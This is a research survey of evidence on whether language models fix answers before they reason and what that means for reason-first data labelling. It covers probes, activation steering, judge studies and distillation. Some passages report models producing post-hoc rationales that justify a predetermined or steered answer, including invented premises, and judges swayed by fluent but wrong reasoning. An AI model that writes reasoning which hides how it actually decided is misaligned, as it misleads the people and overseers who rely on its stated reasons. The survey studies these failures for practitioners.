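The researchers judged the probe by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a random question the model ends up answering "yes" higher than a random one it ends up answering "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They shuffled which option was A and which was B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

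They also tested how much the answers depended on the reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with "...". In a separate test, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The ranges below cover all five models.

| Question | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, wrong reasoning |
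|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is this action socially appropriate? | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the first three tasks, the AUC was above 0.9 for every model except Qwen 2.5 1.5B on sport. It was lowest on logical deduction, where reasoning also helped most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, answered 65.4% of these questions correctly without reasoning and 89.6% with it. This fits the idea that models work out these answers as they write.

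Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. In the other two, both on sport, it changed 32% and 52%. This test may understate how much the answers depend on the reasoning, because the prompt still contained four worked examples. The test also left out the questions the models had answered incorrectly, which are the ones where a prior belief does harm.

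Wrong rationales changed more than half of each model's answers on the anachronism task, even though the models rarely needed a rationale for it. The early answer was therefore a default that contrary reasoning could override. This contradicts the objection to reason-first labelling if the objection is that the rationale can't affect the label. However, a confident model may never write a contrary rationale itself, and GPT-5 had to supply the ones used here.

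Of the four tasks, judging whether an action is appropriate is the closest to labelling toxicity, and it shows the strongest signs that the answer was set before the reasoning. The probes predicted almost every answer, and removing the reasoning rarely changed it. Reasoning also made four of the five models slightly less accurate on this task.

To test whether the early signal affects the answer, the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations while the model was writing its response. This changed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Sometimes the model invented a premise that supported the new answer. For example, one model that had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible wrote, after the change, that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. Other times the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion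 that didn't follow from them. The researchers changed the activations throughout the response, including at the answer itself, so the change may have affected the answer directly rather than through the reasoning.

### Whether a predictable answer is a settled one

A probe can predict an answer that the model has not yet settled on. For example, one of the anachronism questions mentions both the beaches of Iwo Jima and an iPhone. A probe that detects the mismatch could predict any competent reasoner's answer, even before the reasoner had worked it out. The researchers suggest that their probes pick up concepts such as "impossible" rather than a stored answer.

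A probe may also detect what the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this on artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. Using Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. Another probe, trained at the same positions to predict the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

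The results were different for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on general-knowledge questions. Even before the model mentioned any option, a probe predicted its final answer 40 percentage points more often than guessing the most common letter would. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was tracking the model's own leaning and not just the correct answer. Han and colleagues don't treat this as proof of a settled decision, since a model can lean towards an answer and still change it.

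### Large reasoning models

Current labelling systems often use reasoning models. An appendix to *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports results for one such model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC before reasoning was above 0.9 on anachronisms, but on the remaining tasks it was considerably lower than for the other models. Adding the probe's direction to the model's activations changed hardly any answers, even on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the chain of thought, but they tested only one.

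In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that question difficulty matters a great deal, even for much larger models. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in the reasoning, they used a probe to predict the final answer and cut the reasoning short to force an answer. A third model read the text so far and reported whether it indicated an answer.

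On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall of facts, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before a reader of the text could tell what the answer would be. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe, the forced answers and the reader all started near chance and improved gradually.

For 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux questions, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout the reasoning. In one of these cases, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed. A labelling rationale like this would look balanced because it discusses every label, even though the discussion had no visible effect on the outcome.

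The model did not always keep its early leaning. On a question about Python 3, the probe's prediction was first the answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to the correct answer.

Boppana and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs. On MMLU-Redux, answers were generally easier to predict at the start of reasoning in larger models, probably because these models have memorised more of the facts. A more capable labeller may therefore reach more of its labels before it reasons.

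The same pattern appears in decisions that resemble binary labels. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, such as a search function, to answer a request. Before the first reasoning token, the probes reached an AUC above 0.9 for both Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. Their predictions at the start and end of the reasoning matched more than 80% of the time. Some of these decisions may have been obvious from the prompt, because the available tools sometimes had nothing to do with the request.

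The strongest change to the early signal reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. It reversed more of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first than when it didn't. The reasoning often justified the new decision instead of correcting it. In one example, a user asked for a song and the only tool set the volume. The altered model's reasoning justified using the tool, and the model set the volume to 100. The Qwen3-4B result contrasts with the result for GPT-OSS 20B, so a reasoning model's resistance to such changes seems to depend on the model or the task.

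Even when a model needs its reasoning, it may settle on an answer long before it stops writing. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three models after each sentence and asked for an answer. They used hard maths, logic and science problems, and kept only cases in which reasoning had clearly raised the model's confidence. Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence, on average around the middle of the reasoning. Gemma 4 26B often reached this point after 13–23% of the text, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43–68%.

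After the jump, the models continued to express doubt and recheck their work, but this had little effect on the answer. In a test on GPT-OSS 20B, changing 20% of the numbers after the jump left the answer unchanged in 95% of runs. Changing 20% of the numbers before the jump left it unchanged in only 61%, although this part of the test also removed the later text, where the model might have caught the errors. A reason-first response can therefore contain some reasoning that helps to choose the label, followed by reasoning that comes after the choice.

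The effect of reasoning also depends on the model's training. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of eight models before and after reasoning, mostly on commonsense and analytical questions. Reasoning changed the answer in 25% of cases for ordinary instruction-tuned models, 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and 65% for smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. These smaller models were also much less certain before they reasoned.

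Lewis-Lim and colleagues note that an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was post-hoc. A model may shift toward another answer while reasoning and then return to its first choice. With QwQ-32B, the probability of the final answer sometimes changed noticeably during the reasoning even though the answer stayed the same.

### Prompts that make a model consider the opposite

A confident model may rarely write the case against its first answer, but a prompt can ask for it. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Failing to Falsify* with a game that psychologists have used to study confirmation bias since 1960. A model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule. It guesses the rule, proposes three new numbers, learns whether they fit, and repeats this for up to 45 turns. A biased player proposes numbers that fit its current guess. Suppose the guess is "even numbers"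 and the real rule is "increasing numbers". The numbers 8, 10, 12 fit both rules, so the player can't learn from them that its guess is wrong. It could learn this by testing 1, 2, 3, which fit only the real rule.

Jhaveri and colleagues compared a standard prompt with two that they adapted from studies of people. In "Think-in-Opposites", they told the model to pick a property of its last test and propose numbers with the opposite property. In "Dual-Goal", they asked it to find two rules, one for numbers that fit and one for numbers that don't. The table gives the average share of games in which the models found the rule, calculated from the published results for each model.

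| Prompt | Six models with reasoning on | Five models with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 19% |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 13% |

The published summary reports an improvement from 42% to 56%, which matches the average of the two new prompts for models with reasoning on. These models also ran more tests that could prove their guesses wrong. With reasoning off, Think-in-Opposites helped a little, but Dual-Goal made the results worse.

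Reasoning alone did not reduce the bias. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B's success rate at finding rules under the standard prompt rose from 33% to 41%. But for every 100 tests that agreed with its guess, the number that contradicted it fell from 50 to 14.

The game measures how a model chooses new evidence, while a labeller usually has all its evidence in the item. The closest equivalent in labelling is choosing which phrases to quote and which readings to consider. The results therefore give some support to prompts that ask for both a hostile and a harmless reading, but Jhaveri and colleagues did not test whether such prompts improve labels.

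### Which labelling tasks are most exposed

An early answer is most likely to bias a model's reasoning on tasks that the model can answer without reasoning. These include many common labelling tasks, such as judging sentiment, toxicity and whether a remark is appropriate. The bias is less likely on tasks that require a calculation, several linked rules or a comparison of distant passages, because the model has no confident early answer for its reasoning to justify. Which tasks are most affected also depends on the model, and the results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that this changes as models learn more.

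*Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024), a study of real labelling tasks, is consistent with this. The researchers had models label the emotions or moral values in short texts, using prompts that contained 15 examples with labels and expert-written reasons. To estimate how each model would label from prior belief alone, they shuffled the examples so that the texts, labels and reasons no longer matched. When given the correct examples, the larger models produced labels closer to those they gave with the shuffled examples than to the human labels. Their reasoning was mostly coherent and relevant, but it routinely missed nuances such as sarcasm. The study tested only 100 texts per dataset, on models that are now old. More recently, *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (Dong, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning mostly did not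 help two leading models with yes-or-no judgements of sensitivity and quality at Netflix.

A label can be exposed to confirmation bias and still be correct. A model's first impression of an obvious insult is usually right, so a short rationale that defends it does little harm. The risk is mostly in items whose surface features suggest the wrong label, such as the sarcastic but arguably harmless comment about buses. The model may be confidently wrong about these items, and its rationale is likely to repeat the mistake.

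Comparing bare labels with reason-first labels, as in the consistency check described earlier, shows a developer where reasoning changes the label. But when the model is confidently wrong, it gives the same label both times, so a person also needs to check some of the confident labels that didn't change.

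## Comparisons of labels with human and gold labels

One way to test reason-first labelling is to check whether its labels agree better with people's. Most studies that do this compare a model that reasons before it labels with one that doesn't reason at all. They measure how much writing a rationale helps or hurts, not confirmation bias itself. The order swaps test that bias more closely.

### Scoring texts with and without reasons

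*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four LLM judges on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. In the scoring tests, a judge rated each response from 1 to 9, either immediately or after writing a brief explanation. The researchers then checked whether the better response had the higher score.

They read the scores in two ways. One was to take the most probable number. The other was to take the mean, which weights each number k by its probability:

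mean score = Σ k × P(k)

If a judge gives a score of 7 a probability of 0.6 and a score of 8 a probability of 0.4, its most probable score is 7 and its mean score is 7.4.

With mean scores, the judges were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. The result was different when a judge named the better response instead of scoring both. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs. The table uses mean scores, and the judge saw one response at a time when scoring.

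| Judge | Scoring, reasons first | Scoring, no reasons | Direct choice, reasons first | Direct choice, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

Reasoning lowered the three small models' results by 7 to 11 points when they scored responses, but raised them by 5 to 21 points when they chose directly between two responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts at once is harder, so a small model needs the intermediate steps. Still, each small model did best when it scored responses without giving reasons. GPT-4o did slightly better without reasons in both set-ups.

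The kind of task doesn't fully explain the losses. On the maths and code part of RewardBench, where reasoning should be most useful, Llama's scores identified the better response 70.2% of the time with reasons and 81.9% without. However, the researchers used only one reasoning prompt per set-up, and each asked for a brief explanation. A longer or better-designed prompt might have led to smaller losses.

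### Sharpening

Wang and colleagues attribute the small models' losses in scoring to sharpening, in which writing a rationale leads a judge to put most of its probability on the score that the rationale supports, instead of spreading it over several scores. Converted to the 1-to-9 scale, the average standard deviation of Llama's scores was 0.81 without reasons and 0.48 with them. GPT-4o's fell from 0.82 to 0.31.

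An invented example shows where the uncertainty goes. Suppose a model gives the bus comment a 0.60 probability of being toxic when it labels immediately. When it reasons first, 60% of its rationales dwell on the insult and 40% on the complaint about buses. It then answers "toxic" with a probability of 0.95 after a rationale about the insult, and 0.075 after one about the complaint. Over many rationales,

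P(toxic) = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.075 = 0.60

The model is consistent, since reasoning doesn't change its overall probability. But a developer who samples one rationale sees a probability of either 0.95 or 0.075, so the model looks nearly certain either way.

The variance of the label shows how much uncertainty has disappeared. With "toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, the total variance is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The average variance left after the model has written a rationale is

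0.60 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.075 × 0.925 = 0.056

The other 0.184, about 77% of the total, comes from which rationale the model happened to write. One sample can't reveal it.

Sampling several rationales and averaging the resulting probabilities can restore the lost uncertainty. If three of five rationales focus on the insult and each gives a probability of 0.95, while the other two each give 0.075, the average is (3 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.075) / 5 = 0.60. Storing only the majority label would discard that uncertainty. Averaging also requires rationales that differ. Wang and colleagues always took the most probable next token when generating an explanation, so repeating the call would normally have produced the same one. They did not test averaging over several rationales. Averaging also can't correct for a prior belief that tilts most of the rationales one way.

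How much sharpening matters depends on what the developer stores. Mean scores can separate two responses that would tie on their most probable score. Without reasons, Llama's most probable scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and the better response had the higher mean score in 69% of those ties. Across the four judges, removing the reasons raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with mean scores but only 1.4 points with the most probable score, and GPT-4o became 1.1 points less accurate. This evidence against reasoning is therefore much stronger for graded scores than for a single stored category. Developers who use the label's probability to choose items for human review would also lose information to sharpening.

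### Judges trained to reason

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also used RewardBench, but found a large benefit from reasoning. The researchers tested three small Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off. Each model chose the better of two responses and saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model, including when it had thinking mode off and received a written rubric for the category.

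| Category | No thinking | No thinking, with rubric | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 60.1 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 95.3 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 78.5 | 96.1 |

Thinking raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.82 times as much computation. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used 8.16 times as much computation. Combining three answers without thinking added less than one point, so the benefit of thinking didn't come simply from making several attempts.

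These results conflict less with those of Wang and colleagues than they first appear to. In both studies, small models did better with reasoning when they chose directly between two responses. The Qwen3 models had also been trained to reason at length, whereas the other small judges wrote a brief explanation when prompted.

Most of the gain came from the Reasoning and Chat Hard categories. On Safety, which is closest to labelling toxicity, a rubric helped more than thinking and needed only about a quarter more computation than the plain prompt. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety judgements apply a policy, which the rubric stated in detail. Their main results don't include a judge with both a rubric and thinking, so they don't show whether reasoning still helps once the criteria are clear. The rubric also helped only when the model was capable enough. It lowered the Safety accuracy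 of the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, from 47.8% to 44.0%. Thinking improved that model's average by 10 points, but its accuracy on Safety and Chat Hard was still below the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers also added misleading cues to 1,000 items and measured how often the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict. The next table gives the average percentage of unchanged verdicts.

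| Change to the prompt | No thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two responses | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Say that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Name the source of a response | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Mention a demographic identity | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Make the worse response longer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Overall consistency averaged about 91% with thinking and 85% without. The claim about 90% of people is an anchor that could bias a labeller, and thinking reduced its effect without removing it. On Chat Hard, though, naming a source changed slightly more verdicts when thinking was on. Higher consistency also doesn't establish accuracy, since a judge can keep a wrong verdict. Some of the improvement may reflect more decisive preferences, which a weak cue is less likely to reverse.

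### Clinical text and model strength

Reasoning usually made results worse in the largest of these comparisons. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. One prompt asked for only the answer, and the other asked the model to solve the task step by step first. With the step-by-step prompt, 82 models did worse. GPT-4o's average score fell by 3.5 points, DeepSeek-R1's by 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 1.6. Ten of the 13 models that improved gained less than a point.

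Some of these tasks don't involve labels. Classification tasks were scored on accuracy, medical term extraction only on complete and correct entries, and question answering and summarisation on word overlap with a reference text, so the overall average can't show how much labelling suffered. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before responding to either prompt, so its loss came from asking for additional visible steps. One of the follow-up analyses had to exclude models with too few valid responses, so some weaker models probably failed to return a usable answer after reasoning, which would be a formatting problem rather than an error of judgement.

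In follow-up analyses, the relative loss grew with the length of the rationale, from roughly 5% to 15% for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues compared both prompts on the same items, so the loss doesn't just reflect longer rationales on harder items. Reasoning may still cause a larger loss on harder items. The loss was smaller when the rationale mentioned more of the medical concepts in the source text, so a labelling prompt that requires quotations might help, although the team did not test one.

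Reasoning first hurt weaker models more than stronger ones on clinical text, the opposite of what happened when judges chose between two responses. The accuracy formula from the order experiments helps to reconcile these results, since it implies that reasoning helps when rationales point to the right label more often than quick answers do, by a large enough margin. Prometheus chose the better response 48.8% of the time without reasons, no better than guessing, so even mediocre reasoning could help. In many clinical tasks the answer is already in the text, and a weak model that paraphrases the text first has more chances to misread it. Stronger models usually write better rationales but also give better quick answers, so a model's strength alone doesn't predict whether reasoning will help.

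### Hate speech and political stance

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning in an ordinary labelling project. Qwen3.5-122B labelled 25,974 German TikTok comments twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. The prompt asked whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. The required format put each answer before a one-sentence reason, so the model reasoned before labelling only when hidden reasoning was on.

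Reasoning only slightly reduced the share of comments the model flagged, from 32.0% to 30.6%. Human annotators flagged only 21.7% of a test set, even though the researchers had chosen it to include more comments likely to be flagged. A domain expert also labelled 120 comments from that set and disagreed with the reasoning version on 29. In 26 of those, the model had flagged a comment that the expert had not. According to the expert's notes, the model often inferred a reference to immigrants that wasn't in the text or treated criticism of policy as hostility.

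The team then trained small classifiers on each set of labels. Those trained on labels from the reasoning version made 2.8 to 3.4 false alarms for every anti-immigrant comment they missed. The range was 3.1 to 3.9 without reasoning and 1.9 to 2.7 with human labels. Reasoning brought the ratio slightly closer to the one from human labels, but raised the cost of computing time from $7 to about $73.

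Splitting the task into two questions had a larger effect. GPT-5.2 flagged 30.2% of the comments when it answered a single broad question and 21.8% when it answered two narrower ones. The single question had led it to flag comments that combined immigration vocabulary with a negative tone, regardless of what they criticized. With 3,800 training labels, the two-question version raised the classifiers' macro-F1 scores by 0.018 to 0.050.

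Macro-F1 is useful when one label is rare. For each label, precision is the share of items given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of items deserving it that receive it. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose 20 of 100 comments are toxic. A model that labels every comment "not toxic" is 80% accurate, but its F1 is 0.89 for "not toxic" and 0 for "toxic", giving a macro-F1 of 0.44. A model that finds 12 of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 8 others is 84% accurate. Its F1 scores are 0.90 and 0.60, so its macro-F1 is 0.75. The second model is far more useful, but its accuracy is only 4 percentage points higher.

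Even a good summary score can hide the direction of the errors. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three 7-billion-parameter models label tweets, using a neutral prompt and one that allowed brief reasoning first. According to the human labels, 67.5% of the tweets in one set opposed abortion and 43.0% of those in another were hate speech. The models' estimates of these percentages were often far off.

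| Model | Opposes abortion, neutral prompt | Opposes abortion, reasoning | Hate speech, neutral prompt | Hate speech, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 27.9% | 29.6% | 43.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral | 43.9% | 53.9% | 75.2% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43.9% | 40.7% | 70.6% | 68.0% |

Reasoning moved four of the six estimates closer to the human figure, though only Mistral's changed by much. Zephyr's estimate of how common hate speech was became less accurate, but its individual labels seem to have improved. With the neutral prompt, Zephyr missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 others, so its total was correct only because the errors cancelled out. Kotte reports that reasoning reduced the share of hateful tweets Zephyr missed from 31.6% to 20.2%. Together with the new total, this implies about 43 missed tweets and 63 false alarms. That is roughly 30 fewer errors,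 but a developer who compared only the totals would have rejected these labels.

### Items on which people disagree

A gold label based on a majority vote hides how divided the annotators were. If 60% of people call the bus comment harmless and 40% call it toxic, the majority label is "not toxic", even though many people disagreed. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* tested whether models could predict the split. The researchers gave models the original guidelines for datasets on hate speech, emotions and chatbot responses, and asked what proportion of annotators would choose a given label. They measured the average gap between the predicted and actual proportions.

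In 70% of comparisons, ordinary chat models had a smaller gap on the most contested items with step-by-step reasoning than without it. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers beat comparable chat models on these items in only 18% of comparisons, and forcing them to reason for longer rarely helped.

The 18% figure combines cases with different results. When the prompt contained no solved examples, the reasoning models had a smaller average gap than chat models without reasoning on four of the five datasets, though chat models that reasoned step by step did better still. When the prompt contained solved examples, the reasoning models did worse than chat models without reasoning on four of the five. The evidence that reasoning models do worse than chat models prompted to reason is therefore clearer than the evidence that their reasoning is worse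 than none.

To look for a cause, the researchers read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart made different predictions. In 85% of them, DeepSeek-R1 assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat model considered how people from different backgrounds might read the text. Training on problems with a single right answer may encourage DeepSeek-R1's assumption.

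The study also tested whether repeated sampling reveals disagreement. The researchers asked a model for the most likely human label ten times and used the share of each answer as the predicted proportion. Asking once for the proportion was more accurate on contested items in 98% of comparisons. Sampling was usually better at finding the majority label. This is partly because each call asked for the most likely label, so a model that correctly expected a 60–40 split could give the same answer all ten times.

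Sampling several rationales can show some of the model's uncertainty that a single rationale doesn't show, but this uncertainty may not match disagreement among people. A developer who needs to know which items people disagree on should ask the model to predict disagreement directly and check its predictions against items with several human labels.

### When a fluent rationale misleads the verdict

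A separate verdict stage carries a further risk, because the label is based on a rationale generated in another call. If the rationale is fluent but wrong, the model may accept it and give the wrong label, even when it would have labelled the item correctly without it.

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave LLM judges a question and another model's answer, with or without the reasoning behind it. The judges had to say immediately whether the answer was correct. In one test, the answers came from Qwen3-8B, which got 23.2% of 500 factual questions right. The table shows how the judges treated those answers, with percentages calculated from the published error rates.

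| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, no reasoning shown | Wrong answers accepted, reasoning shown | Right answers rejected, no reasoning shown | Right answers rejected, reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning made the weak judge much more willing to accept wrong answers. Stronger judges used it to find mistakes, but they also rejected more correct answers. Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, mainly because most of the answers in this set were wrong. On a set with mostly correct answers, the same behaviour could lower accuracy. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, all the judges, even the stronger ones, accepted more answers, including wrong ones.

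To test what influenced the judges, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as a fact about the Earth's orbit, into the reasoning without changing the answers. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers without the statements, 18.4% with them at the start of the reasoning, and 39.2% with them at the end. Making all four statements false did not consistently reduce acceptance further, and when they were at the start, GPT-4o's rate rose from 18.4% to 23.4%. Interrupting the reasoning affected the verdicts at least as much as false content did. A verdict stage may therefore reject a good label with untidy notes or accept a bad one whose notes read well.

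A rationale written before the answer misleads a judge about as much as one written afterwards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer. Some versions added step-by-step reasoning generated together with the answer, and others added a justification written afterwards. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers shown without an explanation, 29.7% of those with a justification written afterwards, and 28.6% of those with step-by-step reasoning. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect.

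The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so the researchers separated their ability to tell right from wrong from their general willingness to accept an answer. Let W be the share of wrong answers a judge rejects, C the share of correct answers it rejects, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

discrimination = z(W) − z(C)

threshold = (z(W) + z(C)) / 2

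A judge with a lower threshold accepts more answers, both correct and incorrect. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average threshold by 0.45, with no clear change in discrimination. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the additional correct acceptances nearly offset the additional mistakes. Generic text that didn't support the answer slightly raised the threshold, which suggests that the content of the explanation mattered.

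Two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although explanations did mislead Luna on a second set of images. Across the group, explanations still misled judges that were asked to reason before the verdict. Asking judges to answer the question themselves first increased rejections of wrong answers by 13% compared with showing the explanation alone, but the benefit varied between models.

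A judge with access to the original item may still not use it properly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critic models reviewed proposed solutions to puzzles and programming problems. In 85–100% of the reviews that wrongly approved a solution, the critic had checked it against the proposer's framing of the problem instead of the original problem. A verdict stage could make the same mistake with the bus comment. If the notes cover only how insulting "genius" is, the verdict stage may judge only that and overlook whether the comment would drive people away.

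Asking a model in general terms to check the rationale may not help much. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested LLM judges on explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, three judges rated 84–89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings hardly distinguished explanations that would lead to a successful request from those that would not. GPT-5.6 Luna did far better when asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. The equivalent in labelling would be to ask whether the comment would still meet the definition of toxic without the quoted phrase.

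These experiments mostly gave the judge a proposed answer and reasons for it. Notes that list evidence for several labels without reaching a conclusion may be less persuasive, but none of the experiments tested such notes. A developer can measure the risk by having a separate call label each item without the notes. A program can then compare the two labels and send disagreements to a person. For items with gold labels, the developer should also count how often the notes turn a correct label into a wrong one and how often they correct a wrong label.

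## Training on reasons written with the answer in view

A faulty rationale at the verdict stage can affect one label, but if another model trains on a set of rationales, their faults can affect every label that model later produces.

Gold labels often come without reasons, because experts can choose a category much faster than they can write an argument for it. Using the gold labels only to filter a model's rationales loses the items that the model gets wrong, which are often the hardest. Showing the model the gold label produces a rationale for every item, but all of them are answer-conditioned. A second model (the student) then trains on the rationales that the first model (the teacher) wrote, a process called distillation.

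### STaR and AnnoLLM

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, combined the two options to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on its own reasoning:

1. The model reasons about each training question and answers it.
2. If the answer is wrong, a new prompt marks the correct answer and the model reasons again.
3. The researchers keep every rationale that ends in the correct answer. They delete the hints, so the hinted rationales look as if the model had written them unaided.
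4. They train the original model on these rationales, then use the new model to start again.

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J reached 60.0% accuracy after training on answers alone, 68.8% with the loop but no hints, and 72.5% with hints. On the GSM8K maths problems, the figures were 5.8%, 10.1% and 10.7%.

Hinted rationales made up only a small part of the training data. They covered 8.5% of the CommonsenseQA training questions, while rationales written without the answer covered 78.2%. On GSM8K they covered 0.5%, and the run with hints also had ten more rounds of training, so the extra 0.6 points may have nothing to do with the hints. STaR shows that a few hinted rationales can fill gaps in a dataset, but not what happens when the whole dataset consists of them.

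In some experiments, the training examples included hints, and the model learned to give the marked answer regardless of its reasoning. For example, when asked where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, the model reasoned that people wait for flights at airports but answered "train station", the marked option. A filter that checks only the final answer would keep this rationale.

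A developer can also run the loop without hints, as *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes. But Zelikman and colleagues warn that the filter works poorly when there are few possible answers, because a model can guess correctly after bad reasoning. Suppose 60% of a model's rationales are sound and always reach the gold label, while the other 40% are worthless and reach a label at random. With two labels, the filter keeps

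0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80

of the rationales, and a quarter of those it keeps are worthless. With five labels, it keeps 68%, of which about 12% are worthless. Many labelling tasks have only two labels. Showing the gold label makes the filter weaker still, since nearly every rationale then reaches it.

He, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *AnnoLLM*, used explanations written from known labels in prompts rather than in training data. One of their tasks was to judge whether a keyword was relevant to a search query. They gave ChatGPT four examples with gold labels and asked it to explain each label. An older model, text-davinci-003, then labelled new items using a prompt that contained the examples and explanations. They call the method "explain-then-annotate", although ChatGPT saw each label before explaining it.

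The method labelled 75.60% of 1,000 test items correctly, compared with 67.80% for a prompt with eight unexplained examples and 71.5% for crowdworkers. When ChatGPT had to explain the examples without seeing their labels, accuracy was 72.84%. He and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT sometimes explained a wrong answer. With only four examples in the prompt, one bad explanation could lower accuracy considerably.

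ChatGPT's explanations usually stated the label first. Removing that opening sentence, which brings the examples closer to giving the reason first, lowered accuracy from 75.60% to 74.76%, too small a difference to favour either order. The new items also avoided one problem with answer-conditioned rationales, because the prompt never included their own gold labels.

### Three measures of dependence on the answer

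The teacher model knows the answer when it writes its reasoning, so it draws from P(R | Q, A), but a student that has to reason before it answers must draw from P(R | Q). Peng and colleagues argue that such students learn a direct and confident style of reasoning that works only when the answer is already known.

They studied this with general requests to chatbots. Each "answer" was a full response, which Qwen3-Max had refined over several rounds, so it contained far more information than a label. A model then wrote reasoning that led to the response, and the researchers used three measures of how much the reasoning depended on the response.

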